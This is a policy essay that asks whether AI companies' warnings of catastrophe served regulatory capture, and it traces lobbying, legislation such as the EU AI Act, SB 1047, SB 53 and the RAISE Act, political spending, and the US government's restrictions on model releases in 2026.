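Two well-known AI scientists made the accusation that autumn. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider reports that he was especially worried about licensing. In a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun wrote that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

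LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away and stood to lose from restrictions on open ones. That December Meta and IBM launched an alliance to promote open AI. O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, quotes an IBM lobbyist who called the fears about open models "a classic regulatory capture approach". Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in start-ups, and in *The Precautionary Empire* it cites the bootleggers theory to explain why it set up its own political programme. These critics may still be right, but Yandle's theory gives no reason to think that only a law's supporters have a commercial interest in the outcome.

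On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

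A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to harm them, and that the California law it had just supported exempted small companies. But the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are different from those that compete with it, and Anthropic could still want few competitors.

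If AI companies warn of extinction to win favourable rules, they can be expected to ask for binding rules and to still support them when legislators draft them. The rules they support can also be expected to burden small firms or open developers most. A company that warns of catastrophe and then fights the resulting law may be hypocritical, but it is not using the warning to get that law.

### The EU AI Act

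OpenAI failed the first of these tests in Europe. In 2022, according to documents obtained by TIME, it told European officials that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the planned AI Act. In May 2023, the month he testified to the Senate, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the threat within days.

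The final law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Developers of such models must test them for serious dangers and report accidents. Open models below that threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork. In 2023 only a few of the largest companies were training models above the threshold, although more models exceed it as computing gets cheaper.

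Some small companies feared the rules. The French start-up Mistral lobbied against binding obligations for general-purpose models in late 2023, and the French government supported it. But when the European Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the rules, Mistral signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, which is far larger than Mistral, refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

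### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt at binding safety rules for frontier models. The bill passed the legislature in August 2024 and covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and they could have been sued if their carelessness led to a catastrophe.

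OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed this bill, although it could have burdened their smaller rivals more than them. Its fixed costs would have been trivial for Google, and open developers complained that it could make them responsible for what other people did with their models. OpenAI said that Congress should make such rules instead of the states. Andreessen's firm, Ng and LeCun, who had accused AI companies of seeking regulation to hold back competitors, also opposed the bill.

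Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including dropping a planned new regulator and limiting California's power to sue before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, which was well short of an endorsement. Musk backed the bill, though he said the decision was a tough call.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

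### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but nobody needs permission to release a model. Its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed, and Amodei says the company proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to count companies as compliant if they had already accepted federal or European commitments. Meta lobbied against the bill, and trade groups representing Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

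If the law costs a company $5 million a year, the smallest company it fully covers loses 1% of its revenue, and a start-up with $10 million in revenue loses nothing. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then $7 billion, so the law covered Anthropic and spared almost all of its potential competitors. The clean air law Yandle described did the reverse, burdening new plants and sparing old ones.

Anthropic may still have gained from SB 53. It was already publishing safety procedures, so the law added little to its costs and required less careful rivals to publish theirs. A company that voluntarily spends money on safety has a commercial reason to want its competitors to spend it too. But Anthropic's competitors here were OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which can all afford to publish safety procedures.

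New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Clark complained at the time that it could impose fines of millions of dollars on smaller companies for technical breaches. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists the act, SB 53 and an Illinois bill, SB 315, among the laws Anthropic helped to pass.

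### The fight over state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google also asked the White House to support federal rules that would override state AI laws. In May House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing those state laws to a budget bill, without federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposed the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

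By then Altman had reversed his own position. In May 2025, almost exactly two years after he had proposed licences, he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". The change is consistent with the way his warnings had become milder as OpenAI grew. If he had been trying to capture a regulator in 2023, he gave up just as legislators were starting to propose one.

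Companies can also capture the law by keeping it weak. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have benefited from a ban on state rules with nothing to replace them. But they argued for overriding the states on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Talk of extinction would have weakened that case by suggesting that the government should do more.

### The money

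Political spending is a good test of what people in the industry want from the law, because it costs them money. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It favours fast development, light regulation and national rules in place of state ones. According to NOTUS, it raised $50.3 million by the end of the year. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife each gave $12.5 million, which together made up nearly all of the money. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026.

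In 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Seven years later he was funding a campaign against strict AI rules, alongside a man who had accused AI executives of wanting such rules to protect a cartel. Brockman gave the money personally, so it does not prove what OpenAI's policy was, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders wanted to use the law against start-ups.

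Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stronger safeguards and state laws. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then its only disclosed donor, though the group said it had raised nearly $50 million. Meta backs its own committees. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), had found only $1.9 million of spending by them as of 22 June, but that figure is weak evidence.

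The two main networks spent more supporting or opposing Alex Bores than any other candidate. Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress and lost in June. Sledge (2026) analysed the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores.

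Leading the Future then became cautious, spending only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, although its network had reported $34 million in cash. Sledge attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI committees lost their largest general election bet in November, and that most of the Republicans they had backed lost too. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But the losses may simply reflect a bad year for Republicans, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had reported in July that AI alone was not deciding races.

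### Anthropic's proposal for binding rules

Of the four companies, only Anthropic's conduct looks much like what the theory predicts, and it came closer in June 2026. Amodei's essay argues that publishing safety procedures is no longer enough. He wants independent testers to examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

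A threshold based on computing power would again spare most start-ups. Developers of open models have a better reason to worry. Amodei's plan would make developers of advanced models protect their weights from theft, and a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download could hardly comply, nor could it reverse a release. If legislators adopted the plan without an exception for open models, Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competition. But a person who feared those four dangers would also want this restriction, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied it. Anthropic's motive cannot be determined from the text of the law. It might be clearer if the company said which open models it would allow.

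OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for milder rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not stop a release. In July Hassabis suggested an industry-funded standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States.

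Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that all three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open developers do not. The worry that rules would favour these companies applies most to Hassabis's plan, because they would fund the body that judged them. His plan may also be the most likely to be adopted. Three days after he proposed it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same model (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

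### Who gained from the June 2026 order

By then the government had begun to control releases without any law from Congress. In early June Trump signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" for companies to share frontier models with the government. According to Just Security, the order disclaims any power to require licences. But on 12 June the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

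Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and the OpenAI case showed that it was not. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

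On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) showed little sympathy for Anthropic. Days before the ban, Amodei had published his plan for blocking dangerous models, which Masnick described as asking the government for "a regulatory moat". He added, "Be careful what you ask for, Dario." He was harder on the investors who had condemned a much milder order by President Biden and now kept quiet or defended Trump. Their reaction suggests that some complaints about regulatory capture depended on who was in power.

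The companies that had warned most strongly were the first to face restrictions. OpenAI had a fortnight without competition from Anthropic's best model, then faced restrictions of its own. Google, Meta and xAI faced no comparable public ban while two of their rivals were in difficulty. RANE expects Chinese developers to benefit, since foreign customers now know that the US government can cut off an American model overnight. Customers on the government's approved list also got a head start on everyone else.

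The large American companies could still benefit in the long run. An unpublished process favours companies that can telephone the right official, and a start-up with one product might not survive two weeks without that product. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that government vetting can become a barrier that keeps out new companies. If that happens, Anthropic and OpenAI will have gained an advantage from a system they did not design and objected to when it was applied to their own models.

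### Whether distant dangers delayed nearer rules

A weaker accusation is that warnings of extinction keep legislators away from the harms AI does now. Ng (2023) repeats an argument for this from The Atlantic in *Existential Risk?*, a letter written days after the 2023 statement. The argument is that regulators who spend their time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons are not spending it on privacy, transparency or monopolies, where new rules might cost technology companies money. The warnings could distract legislators in this way even though headlines about extinction don't make the public care less about present harms.

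The laws give the argument little support. Most of the EU AI Act concerns present uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and identifying faces, and legislators kept those provisions when they added the rules on systemic risk. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to protect users who talk of suicide. Legislators worried about one kind of danger seem to have been more willing to act on the other.

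Ordinary lobbying seems to have been more effective than warnings of extinction at holding back rules on present harms. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, and in 2025 it postponed the law after businesses complained about the cost. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected would have blocked many state laws on fake sexual images and biased hiring software, as well as laws on catastrophic risks. Its supporters cited competition with China.

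The accusation is more convincing when companies support proposals that would take years to enact. In 2023 Altman called for an international agency to oversee superintelligence while OpenAI tried to weaken a European law that was nearly finished. A company can support a distant treaty without changing what it does, and use the treaty as a reason to delay a law that would bind it next year. OpenAI's preference for federal rules over California's had much the same effect in 2024, since Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.
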